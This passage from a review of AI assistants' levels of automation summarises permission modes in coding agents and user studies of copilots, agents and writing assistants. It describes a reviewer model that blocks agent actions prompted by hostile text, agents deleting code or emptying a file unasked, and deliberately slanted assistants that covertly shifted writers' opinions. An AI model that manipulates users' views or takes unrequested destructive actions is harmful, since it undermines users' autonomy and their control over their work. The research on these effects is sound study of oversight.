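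*Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Mirsky's six-level scale, on which an agent reaches level 3 only if it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. The paper's agents sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they stayed at level 2 because they couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners. More permissions would not have given them that judgement.

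The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also does not reliably separate it from capability. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. Its level depends on the least user involvement with which it succeeds. But a weak agent that can't finish without a collaborator and a strong agent designed to wait for one would both score level 2.

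Developers can also choose a lower level than an agent is capable of. Morris and colleagues think this may be better for teaching, enjoyment or safety, for example when a learner driver practises in a car that can't drive itself.

Even when the level of automation can be chosen freely, greater reliability favours a higher level, without any change in what the user wants. Horvitz's rule shows why. Let r be the probability that LookOut fills in the appointment correctly. Suppose a wrong appointment is as bad as an unwanted one, and that a user shown the details first would refuse either. LookOut should then act without asking only if p × r, the chance that the appointment is both wanted and right, is above 0.80. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.80, p × r is 0.72 and LookOut should ask. If r rises to 0.95, p × r is about 0.86 and it should go ahead.

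This assumes that the harm of a mistake, H, stays the same. If users grow complacent and repairs take longer, H rises and the threshold rises with it. A designer who updates r but not H will then automate too much.

Microsoft expects the same upward movement, and says work that suits an editor today may suit a director in a year. It calls the four patterns "a diagnostic, not a progression", and says the choice should depend on whether the work has a clear specification, a measurable standard, and results that agents can check themselves. Programming meets all three criteria, because an agent can run tests on its code. A legal memo has no such test, so a more capable model might still need an editor. Microsoft sells agents and benefits when companies hand over more work, but its criteria also give companies a reason to wait.

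### How products set the level in late 2026

Current products offer several settings, and their makers usually describe them by what the software may do without asking.

| Setting | Example | What goes ahead without asking | When the user has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | GitHub Copilot's line completions | Nothing | Before each suggestion enters the file |
| Edits shown for review | Gemini's preview card in Google Sheets | Working out the change | Before the change |
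| Permission prompts | Claude Code, Manual mode | Reading files | Before most edits, commands and uses of the network |
| Edits reviewed afterwards | Claude Code, accept edits mode | Edits and common file commands in the working folder | After those changes, and before most other commands |
| Plan first | Claude Code and Copilot in Excel, plan mode | Exploring and drafting a plan | Before the edits begin |
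| Automatic approval | Claude Code, auto mode | Actions that pass an automatic check | While the agent works, and before any action the user has reserved |
| Advance approval | Claude Code, don't ask mode | Only tools the user has already approved | When choosing the tools |
| Almost no checks | Claude Code, bypass permissions mode | Nearly everything | Mostly before starting |

The Claude Code settings, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, can't be ranked neatly by level of automation. Like the highest settings, "don't ask" mode never interrupts the user, but it may only let the agent run one set of tests. Anthropic recommends it for automated scripts, and recommends "bypass permissions" mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, where the agent can't reach anything important.

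In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, this model blocks actions that go beyond the request, involve systems it doesn't recognise, or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The user therefore gives fewer approvals and has fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding. Anthropic warns that the mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

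Plan mode can lead to quite different levels of automation. When the plan is ready, the user can edit it in a text editor, ask for changes, or approve it. The approval options include reviewing each edit by hand and letting the agent continue in auto mode. Choosing auto mode takes the user in one step from an agent that can't edit the code to one that can make a long series of edits unprompted.

Users can also set rules for particular actions. They might let the agent edit freely but require it to ask before publishing code to a shared repository, or block that action altogether. A block applies in every mode. These rules are similar to the delegation Miller recommended for uncrewed aircraft, in which each task has its own level of authority. Users can change the mode only through the program's controls, not by asking in the chat, so an ambiguous message can't change the agent's authority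 by accident.

Most people probably never change the starting mode, so the maker's default matters a great deal, and Anthropic has quickly raised the level of automation in its default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as a research preview. At that time, Claude Code by default asked before every file edit and command. Auto mode became available to all users in July and then became the starting mode for subscribers on some plans. According to the current documentation, it is now the starting mode on every plan for people working in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

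Better models may be part of the reason. Auto mode doesn't support several older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which is consistent with capability limiting the level of automation. But Anthropic also recommends auto mode for reducing "prompt fatigue", and it added the reviewing model at the same time, so it's unclear from the new default how much of the rise is due to reliability.

Employers can also make Manual the starting mode for all their programmers, or remove auto mode as an option. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data, start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, though their programmers can still switch to auto mode during a session.

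## Experiments comparing software assistants at different levels

Switching Claude Code from Manual to auto mode changes its level of automation but not its model. Experiments on software assistants rarely isolate the level of automation this way. Many compare two products or prototypes that also differ in several other ways, which probably explains why two experiments from 2025 seem to contradict each other. People got more done with the less automated assistant in one experiment and with the more automated assistant in the other.

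### Guidance against full automation

Khurana and colleagues built two copilots for Google Sheets and Figma, an application for designing web pages and apps. AutoCopilot tried to carry out every request in full. GuidedCopilot wrote step-by-step instructions, with pictures of the buttons and menus the user needed. It also offered to do trivial steps itself, such as sorting a column or drawing a frame, and let the user correct the details before it went ahead.

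Twenty people did four tasks each, two with each copilot. Nine had a background in computer science, and none had used Figma. The researchers chose tasks that took several steps and prompts. In Sheets, for example, people had to find the top five products and chart their sales by region. In Figma, they had to design a web page with a login section and a display of products.

| | AutoCopilot | GuidedCopilot |
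|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in Sheets | 35% | 88.5% |
| Steps completed in Figma | 20% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the completed part in Sheets | 12% | 82% |
| Accuracy of the completed part in Figma | 5% | 40% |
| People who finished the Sheets task | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| People who finished the Figma task | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Trial-and-error attempts in both applications | 192 | 89 |

Eighteen of the 20 participants felt more in control with GuidedCopilot in Sheets, and 16 felt this way in Figma. One participant said that AutoCopilot seemed to have "a mind of its own" and did everything at once, so it was hard to tell what had gone wrong.

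The totals for trial and error understate the difference in repair work. About three quarters of the attempts with AutoCopilot (roughly 144) involved undoing something it had done wrong. With GuidedCopilot, only 15 per cent of attempts (about 13) corrected the automation, and more than half were improvements, such as resizing a shape or changing a colour. Six people gave up on AutoCopilot altogether.

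Six people still preferred full automation, most of them men who worked in computer science. One wanted a Figma template to improve and had no interest in learning how to make shapes. This preference is reasonable because someone who plans to rework a draft loses little by letting the assistant choose the steps. But technical skill did not always help. Another computer science professional asked AutoCopilot for a simple login page and gave up after a long struggle with elements it kept adding back.

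Some people using GuidedCopilot could not match the pictures in the chat to the buttons on their screen, and others found the instructions too detailed for things they already knew. The researchers therefore tested two improvements in Photoshop with ten more people, six of them novices, who had to add a moon and its reflection to a scene. One played short clips inside the Photoshop window to show the next step. The other skipped instructions for steps the user had already finished.

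All ten participants found the clips easy to use. The four experienced users liked the skipping, and novices liked being able to move between steps. But the software could not follow anyone's progress, so a researcher watched the screen, picked the next clip or instruction, and carried out any step the user asked the copilot to do. The follow-up also had no fully automatic version for comparison. It is useful evidence about how people would like to receive guidance, but it does not show whether a lower level of automation works better in Photoshop.

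### A copilot against a coding agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an agent that can edit files, run commands and browse the web. The participants were 20 students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with each tool on the same type of task: fixing bugs in established Python packages, adding a feature such as a dark mode to a charting library, or collecting data from the web and analysing it.

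The students produced correct solutions 25 per cent of the time with Copilot (5 out of 20) and 60 per cent with OpenHands (12 out of 20; p = 0.02). A correct solution took an average of 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with OpenHands.

The researchers calculated the time saved with OpenHands by counting only the periods when the agent had stopped and the student was reading its work or writing the next message. The average rose to 27.9 minutes when they included the agent's working time. The students therefore did not get their solutions any sooner, but they had time for something else while the agent worked. In the experiment they had nothing else to do, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there".

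The averages also leave out every failed attempt, so they compare a few successes with Copilot to a larger and different set of successes with OpenHands. For example, nobody solved either of the data analysis tasks with Copilot, so those tasks affect only the OpenHands average.

In a survey afterwards, students said that OpenHands took less mental effort and let them do things they could not do with Copilot. Their answers showed no clear difference between the tools in speed, satisfaction or staying in the flow. Fifty-five per cent said they understood Copilot's output better, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). One student had to ask OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. The students leaned towards continuing with Copilot (p = 0.04), even though they had solved more tasks with OpenHands.

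Valerie Chen, Graham Neubig and Robert Brennan were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands. Chen and Neubig were also at Carnegie Mellon University, as was the fourth author, Ameet Talwalkar. The company had an interest in a good result for its agent. However, the researchers reported the students' complaints at length and picked four of the six tasks because OpenHands had failed to solve them alone.

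### Why the results point in opposite directions

In both experiments, people got more done with the assistant that was better at the tasks. This happened to be the less automated assistant in Sheets and Figma and the more automated one in programming.

| | Less reliable on the tasks | More reliable on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Higher level of automation | AutoCopilot | OpenHands |
| Lower level of automation | GitHub Copilot | GuidedCopilot |

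To isolate the effect of level, an experiment would have to compare two assistants in the same column. Neither did.

AutoCopilot often failed because it tried to match each request to one of a set of prepared functions. If a request contained several intentions, it might not find one function that covered them all. If a request contained several details, it could attach them to the wrong function, which is why it coloured a whole sheet. Khurana and colleagues left these failures in because commercial copilots of the time made similar mistakes. But they had also chosen tasks with several parts, the kind AutoCopilot handled badly.

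GuidedCopilot used prepared functions too, but it called them one step at a time, after the user had checked the details. When it had no suitable function, the user could still follow the written instructions. GuidedCopilot also ran on a newer model, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, and searched the software's documentation in a different way. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the effects of the automation and the guidance separately. They thought doing so would have made the copilots less realistic.

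GuidedCopilot's lower level of automation probably explains part of its reliability, since breaking a job into small steps lets the user check each one. But an assistant can also break a job into steps without involving the user, as agents do. AutoCopilot's main weakness was that it couldn't do this, and making it ask for approval would not have fixed that.

In the programming experiment, OpenHands had an advantage because it could run its code, read the error messages and try again. It also installed the software the code needed, a chore that took one student about eight minutes with Copilot. An agent could have all these abilities and still ask before every edit. Copilot's level of automation wasn't fixed, because it already had an agent mode that chose which files to change and proposed edits for the user to accept. Students could also choose between several models in Copilot, while OpenHands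 always used Claude Sonnet 3.7.

A little algebra shows how little these results reveal about level. Suppose the effects simply add up. Let L be the number of percentage points that a higher level adds to the work completed, which is negative if a higher level does harm. Let R be what better reliability adds, and G what the instructions and pictures add. GuidedCopilot's advantage in Sheets was 88.5 − 35 = 53.5 points, so

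R + G − L = 53.5.

The result is compatible with higher automation being harmful, harmless or helpful. It could occur if a higher level subtracts 20 points and reliability and guidance together add 33.5, or if a higher level adds 20 points and reliability and guidance together add 73.5. The programming result has the same problem, because its 35-point gain combines the effect of level with the effects of the agent's extra tools.

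### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would use the same model, tools, tasks and on-screen information in every condition. The only difference would be when the assistant had to wait for the user.

The assistants being compared should also make the same mistakes. Researchers could record an agent's work on a sales table, including a sort that moves one column without the others, and replay it to every participant. One group would approve each change before it happened, and another would see a list of the same changes after they had all been made. The researchers could then count how many people in each group found the bad sort and time how long they took to repair it. Manzey and colleagues did something similar with their simulated life-support system, where every aid gave the same wrong diagnosis at the same point.

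The experiment would need at least two error rates, because complacency may set in only when the assistant is nearly always right. It would also need versions with and without GuidedCopilot's pictures and explanations at each level. Otherwise, a benefit of the explanations could be mistaken for a benefit of asking for approval.

Users cannot redirect recorded work, which is a drawback of replaying it. Researchers can hold a live agent's capability fixed, but not its number of mistakes. A user who answers a question early on may prevent an error that would have occurred at a higher level of automation. An experiment should count this as an advantage of the lower level.

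### Assistants that act unasked

AutoCopilot and OpenHands both waited for a request. An assistant can also start work without being asked, as Horvitz's LookOut did with calendar appointments. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested this in programming. All three versions of its assistant used the same GPT-4 model with the same basic instructions, so differences in capability are a much smaller problem than in the copilot experiments.

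The simplest version responded only to prompts and to comments in the code. A proactive version could also send messages or edit the code by itself. It did so when, for example, the user ran the program, pasted in several lines or did nothing for 30 seconds. The third version was equally proactive, but it showed its activity with a moving cursor and a status bubble and attached conversations to the relevant lines of code.

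Eighteen computer science students used each version to write a small Python program, such as an event scheduler or a word-guessing game. They rated disruption and their awareness of the assistant's actions from 1 to 7.

| | Only responds | Acts unasked | Acts unasked and shows its activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of what the assistant was doing | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
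| Time to interpret each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

Students spent much less time interpreting each response from the proactive versions, and some said they felt more efficient. But task times did not differ significantly between the versions, and averaged 16 minutes 46 seconds. The shorter interpretation times could mean that the assistant offered more relevant help or that the students looked at it less carefully. Several students said they had lost some understanding of their code.

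Both proactive versions were significantly more disruptive than the one that only responded. Showing the assistant's activity seemed to reduce the disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The display may still have helped, since eight students said the visible cursor and status made them more aware of what the assistant was doing, though a few found them distracting.

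Six students worried about relying on the assistant too much and losing control. One described "fighting against the AI" over how to plan the task, because it made its own changes to the code during the implementation phase. Others felt they could steer it well enough, and one liked that it kept asking whether to write the code or only make suggestions.

Students used 53 per cent of the assistant's 398 uninvited actions, ignored or missed 35 per cent, and found 12 per cent disruptive. Their responses depended considerably on timing. They responded well when the assistant stepped in after they had pasted several lines or run the program. A pause in typing was a poor signal, because students who had stopped were often thinking. In terms of Horvitz's rule, the assistant overestimated the probability that they wanted help. A designer could correct this by choosing better moments to intervene,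 while still letting the assistant act unasked.

### Newer comparisons with stronger models

The models in all these experiments are now badly out of date. Agents in late 2026 often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so fixing a small bug in a Python package is no longer a demanding test. Spreadsheet agents have also improved. In a February 2026 experiment at Microsoft, people used an Excel agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to build whole household budgets, typically with several tables and charts.

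With an agent like that, AutoCopilot's disadvantage in output would probably shrink and might well reverse, because high automation comes out ahead in the break-even calculation when failures are rare. But serious failures still happen. *From Struggle to Success* (2026), which studied guidance for people who use screen readers, reports that an agent accidentally emptied a participant's Excel file. It treats the incident as a reason to keep step-by-step guidance available even when an agent could do the whole task.

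*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the level of automation alone. Its Excel agent, Pista, stopped whenever it changed data or made a decision that affected later steps. It explained each step and showed the formula, and the user could question it, correct that step alone or try an alternative. The comparison agent had the same capability and also used Gemini 3.0 Flash, but it made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

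Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with each agent. They met 53 per cent of the requirements with Pista and 50 per cent with the other agent. They felt more in control with Pista and explained in more detail what it had done. Twelve felt more ownership of the result.

The success rates were similar, but scores varied too widely to rule out an effect of stopping at each step on output. On a rough calculation that treats the two sets of scores as independent, the true difference could be anything from about 23 percentage points in favour of the other agent to 29 in favour of Pista. People found slightly more problems per session with Pista (2.12 against 1.75), but this difference is also small for 16 people.

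Pista also had explanations, visible formulas and suggested questions that the other agent lacked, so it is unclear how much of the extra feeling of control came from the stops. The added trust may also have had a downside, since it made one participant feel less need to check thoroughly. This is worrying because people were meeting only about half of the requirements.

The household budgets came from an experiment in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested a prototype of the plan mode that Microsoft has since added to Copilot in Excel. In plan mode, the agent could read the workbook but not change it. It asked questions and then wrote a plan of up to seven steps, which the user could edit and run in part or in full. In act mode, the same agent started editing the workbook immediately.

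Twenty-four spreadsheet users tried both modes. Some built a budget and a personal schedule, while others used large tables of data to choose a holiday and a film. In plan mode they answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and only 14 per cent of their requirements came up after it had started editing, compared with 41 per cent in act mode. Planning thus let users make many of their decisions before there were any edits to undo. Tasks also took longer in plan mode, averaging 10.4 minutes compared with 8.8 in act mode.

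Participants were about equally satisfied with the finished workbooks, which had similar contents, but they preferred plan mode on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration, including how well they could steer the agent. Fourteen of the 24 said they liked being able to edit or rearrange the steps, though only two edited the plan directly. Six ran part of the plan before continuing.

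People therefore valued a form of control they seldom used. That control may have been real, because someone who reads a plan and finds nothing to change has had the chance to change it. But plan mode also asked more questions and came with a longer tutorial, either of which could have affected people's ratings. Because tasks such as planning a holiday or a household budget have no correct answer, the experiment could not show whether planning prevented mistakes. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which had an interest in the feature.

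In both Excel experiments, the agent was equally capable at the two levels of automation, and the large differences in output seen in the 2025 copilot experiments did not appear. This fits the view that those differences came more from reliability and tools than from level. But the samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect of level, and neither experiment controlled which mistakes people had to find.

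Assistants built on the same model can lead to different results. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game based on tic-tac-toe with GPT-4.1. Half used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt all the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements.

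Part of the gap arose because the experiment kept the chatbot from giving help that the model could have given. A chatbot that read the students' code and explained exactly what to change would probably have been much more useful, while still leaving them to write the code. With the restricted chatbot, students who knew more about web programming did better, while nearly everyone did well with the agent regardless of background.

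The agent's users understood their own code less well, and their questionnaire answers suggest they were aware of this. Students in both groups still preferred the agent to the chatbot for new tasks, though most wanted to be able to switch between them.

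## Writing with AI: authorship, influence and the feeling of control

Most people who tried both copilots in Google Sheets and Figma felt more in control with the less automated one. That feeling can be wrong, because a writer can approve every suggested word and still argue something they would not have argued alone. Experiments on writing are therefore a good test of how far people can trust the feeling.

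### Measuring the feeling

The simplest way to measure felt control is to ask people to rate it. Psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people deliberately make a movement that has an effect a moment later, they judge the delay to be shorter than when the same movement is involuntary. The smaller this difference, the weaker their sense of agency, which is the feeling that their actions cause events.

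Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its path, the computer always detected the conflict. The remaining steps were to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. The computer took these over one at a time:

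| Level | Chooses the heading | Enters the heading | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated this delay in nine trials at each level. At level 4, where they pressed nothing, they timed it from a light and a sound that marked the computer's action. After each set of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

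The delays seemed longer with each step up in automation, and the ratings fell. At the first three levels, the aircraft turned only if the person pressed the button, so people could approve or prevent the turn equally at each level. Yet they felt less responsible for it when the computer had chosen the heading, and even less when it had also entered the heading. Someone who clicks "Apply" on a change that an assistant has worked out is in much the same position as a person at level 3. The lower ratings were accurate in one respect, because people had contributed less.

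The two measures had a strong negative correlation within each participant, averaging −0.84. This is weaker support for intentional binding than it seems, because each correlation is based on only four points, one per level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily with the level will correlate strongly. The level also made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay.

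Reliability may have changed along with the level of automation. A computer probably picks better headings than a novice, and Berberian and colleagues do not report how often the manoeuvres worked at each level. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* found that reliability also affects the feeling of control.

Berberian and colleagues also did not establish whether people who feel more in control perform better. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes a proposal that losing the sense of agency over a machine is one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem. The flight experiment could not test this because participants never had to take over from failed automation.

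### Whose text is it?

Researchers who study writing often ask about ownership, or how far a text feels like the writer's own. In 2023, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues had 131 people each write three short argumentative essays: one without help, one with suggestions for the next sentence and one with suggestions for the next paragraph (*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, 2024). In the two essays with help, writers could press Tab to get up to five continuations from GPT-3, which they could accept, edit or dismiss. They had the same control over both kinds of suggestion, but accepting a paragraph added much more text than accepting a sentence.

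| Change compared with writing alone | Next sentence | Next paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the essay (scale of 1 to 7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Feeling of ownership (1 to 20) | −3.66 | −5.65 |
| Satisfaction with the essay (1 to 20) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Felt influence of the AI (1 to 20) | +5.07 | +5.91 |

Paragraph suggestions produced slightly better essays but reduced writers' sense of ownership the most. They helped people who did not write regularly the most, improving their essays by 0.53 points. They had no significant effect on professional writers, but there were only about seven of them. Sentence suggestions, the intermediate level of automation, were a poor compromise. They left writers the least satisfied and made the essays worse than no help at all, perhaps because writers had to keep switching between composing and judging suggestions.

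GPT-3 is now so old that the quality results are mainly of historical interest, but the finding about loss of ownership has held up better. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reports the same pattern from other research: the less people write themselves, the less they feel the text is theirs. In one study it describes, academic writers valued the ideas in their work, while creative writers valued the language. An assistant that rewrites every sentence but keeps the argument may therefore weaken a novelist's sense of ownership more than a scientist's.

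The interface can restore some of the feeling of control. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* describes another study in which writers felt more agency and ownership when the software tracked which text had come from the AI. *AnchoredAI* (2025) found that attaching an AI's comments to the passages they concern also improves both.

Feelings of control and ownership do not always change together. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of a GPT-3 draft for another, chose one from three finished cards, and were given one without a choice. They felt more in control when they could edit than when they chose or were given a card, and those last two felt much alike. But all three AI methods reduced their feeling of ownership, with no significant differences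 between the methods.

Most people nevertheless signed the AI's postcards as their own. With each method, only six or seven of the 30 people credited the AI when they posted their cards on a website. One participant argued that AI "is really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". In a second experiment, 96 people received a finished card and picked its author or authors from a list that included the AI, and 71 credited it. The participants were different, but the list probably explains much of the increase. Signing a text is therefore weak evidence that someone feels like its author.

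The second experiment also gave participants a card attributed to a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written all the cards. Participants contributed nothing to the text in either case, but they felt somewhat more ownership when they thought the ghostwriter was an AI, so felt ownership depends partly on what people believe about their helper.

People can also be happy with a text that doesn't sound like them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and 27 of these relied on it heavily. The heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI found theirs, but they were about as satisfied with them.

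The heavy users' essays were also 69 per cent more likely to take a neutral position. The AI may have weakened their opinions, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with no strong view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write.

### Influence that writers do not notice

A stronger test of influence is to give writers an assistant with a known slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept the suggested text one word at a time.

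For one group of writers, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for another group, that it is bad. At first, the assistant tended to side with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence.

This is a low level of automation, since nothing enters the text until the writer accepts it. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant. Even so, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

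Haste explains some of this shift. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to +1 (good for society), the assistant moved the posts of people who took less than 160 seconds by 0.38. But it also moved the posts of people who took four to six minutes, more than enough time to write five sentences, by 0.20.

The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

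Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who shared the assistant's view thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. These groups are approximate, because the researchers asked people about their earlier opinions only after the task. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

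*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger follow-up by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. An assistant based on GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of testing, and its users' opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so new information cannot explain the whole effect.

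About 30 per cent of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions also shifted. These users were not a random group, so the comparison is less reliable than the main result. Still, it suggests a limit of step-by-step approval, because writers have to read a suggestion before they can reject it, and by then it may have influenced them. In Endsley and Kaber's terms, the writers and the assistant both generated options, but only the writers selected among them.

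The second experiment fixed a weakness of the 2023 experiment by measuring opinions weeks before the writing task. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant, now based on GPT-4, shifted their opinions towards the assistant's, while those without one did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the assistant's users called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

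Williams-Ceci and colleagues also told some participants about the bias, either before or straight after they wrote. Neither message reduced the shift.

Warnings worked better when the AI argued openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with GPT-4.1, which tried to talk them out of views that most orthodox economists reject. GPT-4.1 was less persuasive when people had first read that it was biased towards the party they opposed. People may find it easier to discount an opponent's argument than an AI's suggestion for the next few words of their own sentence. But only this warning appealed to party loyalty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

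Nobody yet knows why writing with a biased assistant changes opinions. People might adjust their views to match what they have written, or infer their views from it. The assistant's arguments might also come to mind more easily afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues found that the slant was present from the first sentence and did not build up, which makes gradual persuasion by good arguments less likely.

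The experiments measured only short-term effects and used assistants that the researchers had deliberately slanted. A commercial assistant's bias may be weaker or less consistent. However, newer models would not necessarily remove the problem, because the slant came from the instructions and not from a lack of ability.

Unnoticed influence can also have good results. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked?* describes an experiment in which people used AI suggestions to write evaluations of job candidates and then proposed salaries. They normally offered "Jennifer" much less than "John", but the gap largely disappeared when the suggestions emphasised analytical ability and confidence. An employer might welcome this, but the evaluators had no more control over their judgement than if the suggestions had widened the gap.

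### Asking for grammar and getting a new argument

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether writing a full draft before turning to AI protects the writer's meaning. They used essays on self-driving cars that 86 students had written in 2021. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the first drafts, then compared the results with the students' own revisions.

One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but left the conclusion unchanged, so the two contradicted each other. A writer expecting only grammar corrections could easily approve such a change because the new sentence reads smoothly.

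The models also changed the style. When asked for minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, which makes an essay less personal. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any type of word by less than 5 per cent.

No writer reviewed these edits, so the analysis shows what the models proposed but not how much of it people would have accepted. The models also received an expert's feedback on each draft, some of it about content, which may have led them to change more than grammar. Larger models might follow the instruction more closely.

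Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether writers catch an assistant's mistakes. Forty-eight people had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with GPT-3.5. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar error in two of every five suggestions. Half the participants had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half a longer one that also explained how it generates suggestions.

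People who had seen the explanation found the assistant easier to use but left more grammatical errors in their letters. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. The evidence is thin, however, because only 42 per cent of those who saw the explanation were native English speakers, compared with 67 per cent of those who didn't, and a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite. In interviews, participants' sense of control seemed to come more from what the assistant let them do than from what they knew about it. A new button or instruction box might therefore make users feel more in control without making them better at checking.

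### What a rating of control is worth

People's ratings of control or ownership are a fairly good guide to how much of the work they did and how many of the decisions they made. Ratings fell when the computer chose the heading and when GPT-3 supplied whole paragraphs. Designers have reason to care about these feelings even if the result is just as good, because people may not want to use a tool that makes them feel like bystanders.

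An assistant's rated level of automation can be a very poor measure of how much power the user has. In a study by Dhillon and colleagues, participants felt much less ownership of the essay even though they could delete or rewrite every suggested paragraph. Jakesch and colleagues' participants chose every word in their posts, and most did not believe the assistant had affected their argument, though on average it had.

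It is debatable whether those writers lost control at all. They could refuse every suggestion, so they kept control in the strict sense of being able to decide, redirect and stop. A newspaper column can also change its readers' minds, and few people would say that those readers had lost control of their opinions. But newspaper readers usually know that a columnist is arguing for something. Most of the writers did not know this about their assistant, so they had no reason to correct for it. They mainly lacked understanding, which a rating of control would not have revealed. Even understanding may not be enough, since the warnings failed.

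Measuring how much an assistant has influenced a text requires knowing what the person would have written without it. Researchers can estimate this from a group that writes alone, but an individual writer can't rewrite the same text as if they had never seen the suggestions. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. An assistant could still reverse a comparison while fixing the grammar, but he would have his own version to check the result against.

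## Understanding the work and keeping the skill

Naaman can check an assistant's edits against his own draft because he can write one. Many people ask an assistant for work they have never learned to do, or have stopped practising, so they cannot check it this way.

### Three losses that need different tests

A spreadsheet assistant might write a formula that looks up each customer's discount in another sheet. A user who doesn't understand the formula may not notice that it returns a neighbouring customer's discount when a name is missing from that sheet. If the assistant writes every such formula, a beginner may never learn to write them, and an accountant who has written them for years may slowly forget how.

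Users can fail to understand a piece of work without losing the skill to do it, and vice versa. An accountant can accept one formula without reading it and still be able to write the next. A beginner can follow an explanation well enough to spot a fault, then forget it by the following week.

| Loss | Whom to study | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Not understanding this piece of work | People doing the same job at different levels of automation | Whether they can explain and repair the result straight afterwards |
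| Not learning a new skill | Beginners, assigned at random to practise with or without help | How well they solve new problems alone, ideally weeks later |
| Losing an old skill | Experienced people, only some of whom start using the assistant | Their unaided performance before and after a long period |

Few large studies measure learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that records of how people use AI products contain millions of observations but don't show what anyone learned, while experiments that test learning have at most about a thousand participants.

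### Following the work in hand

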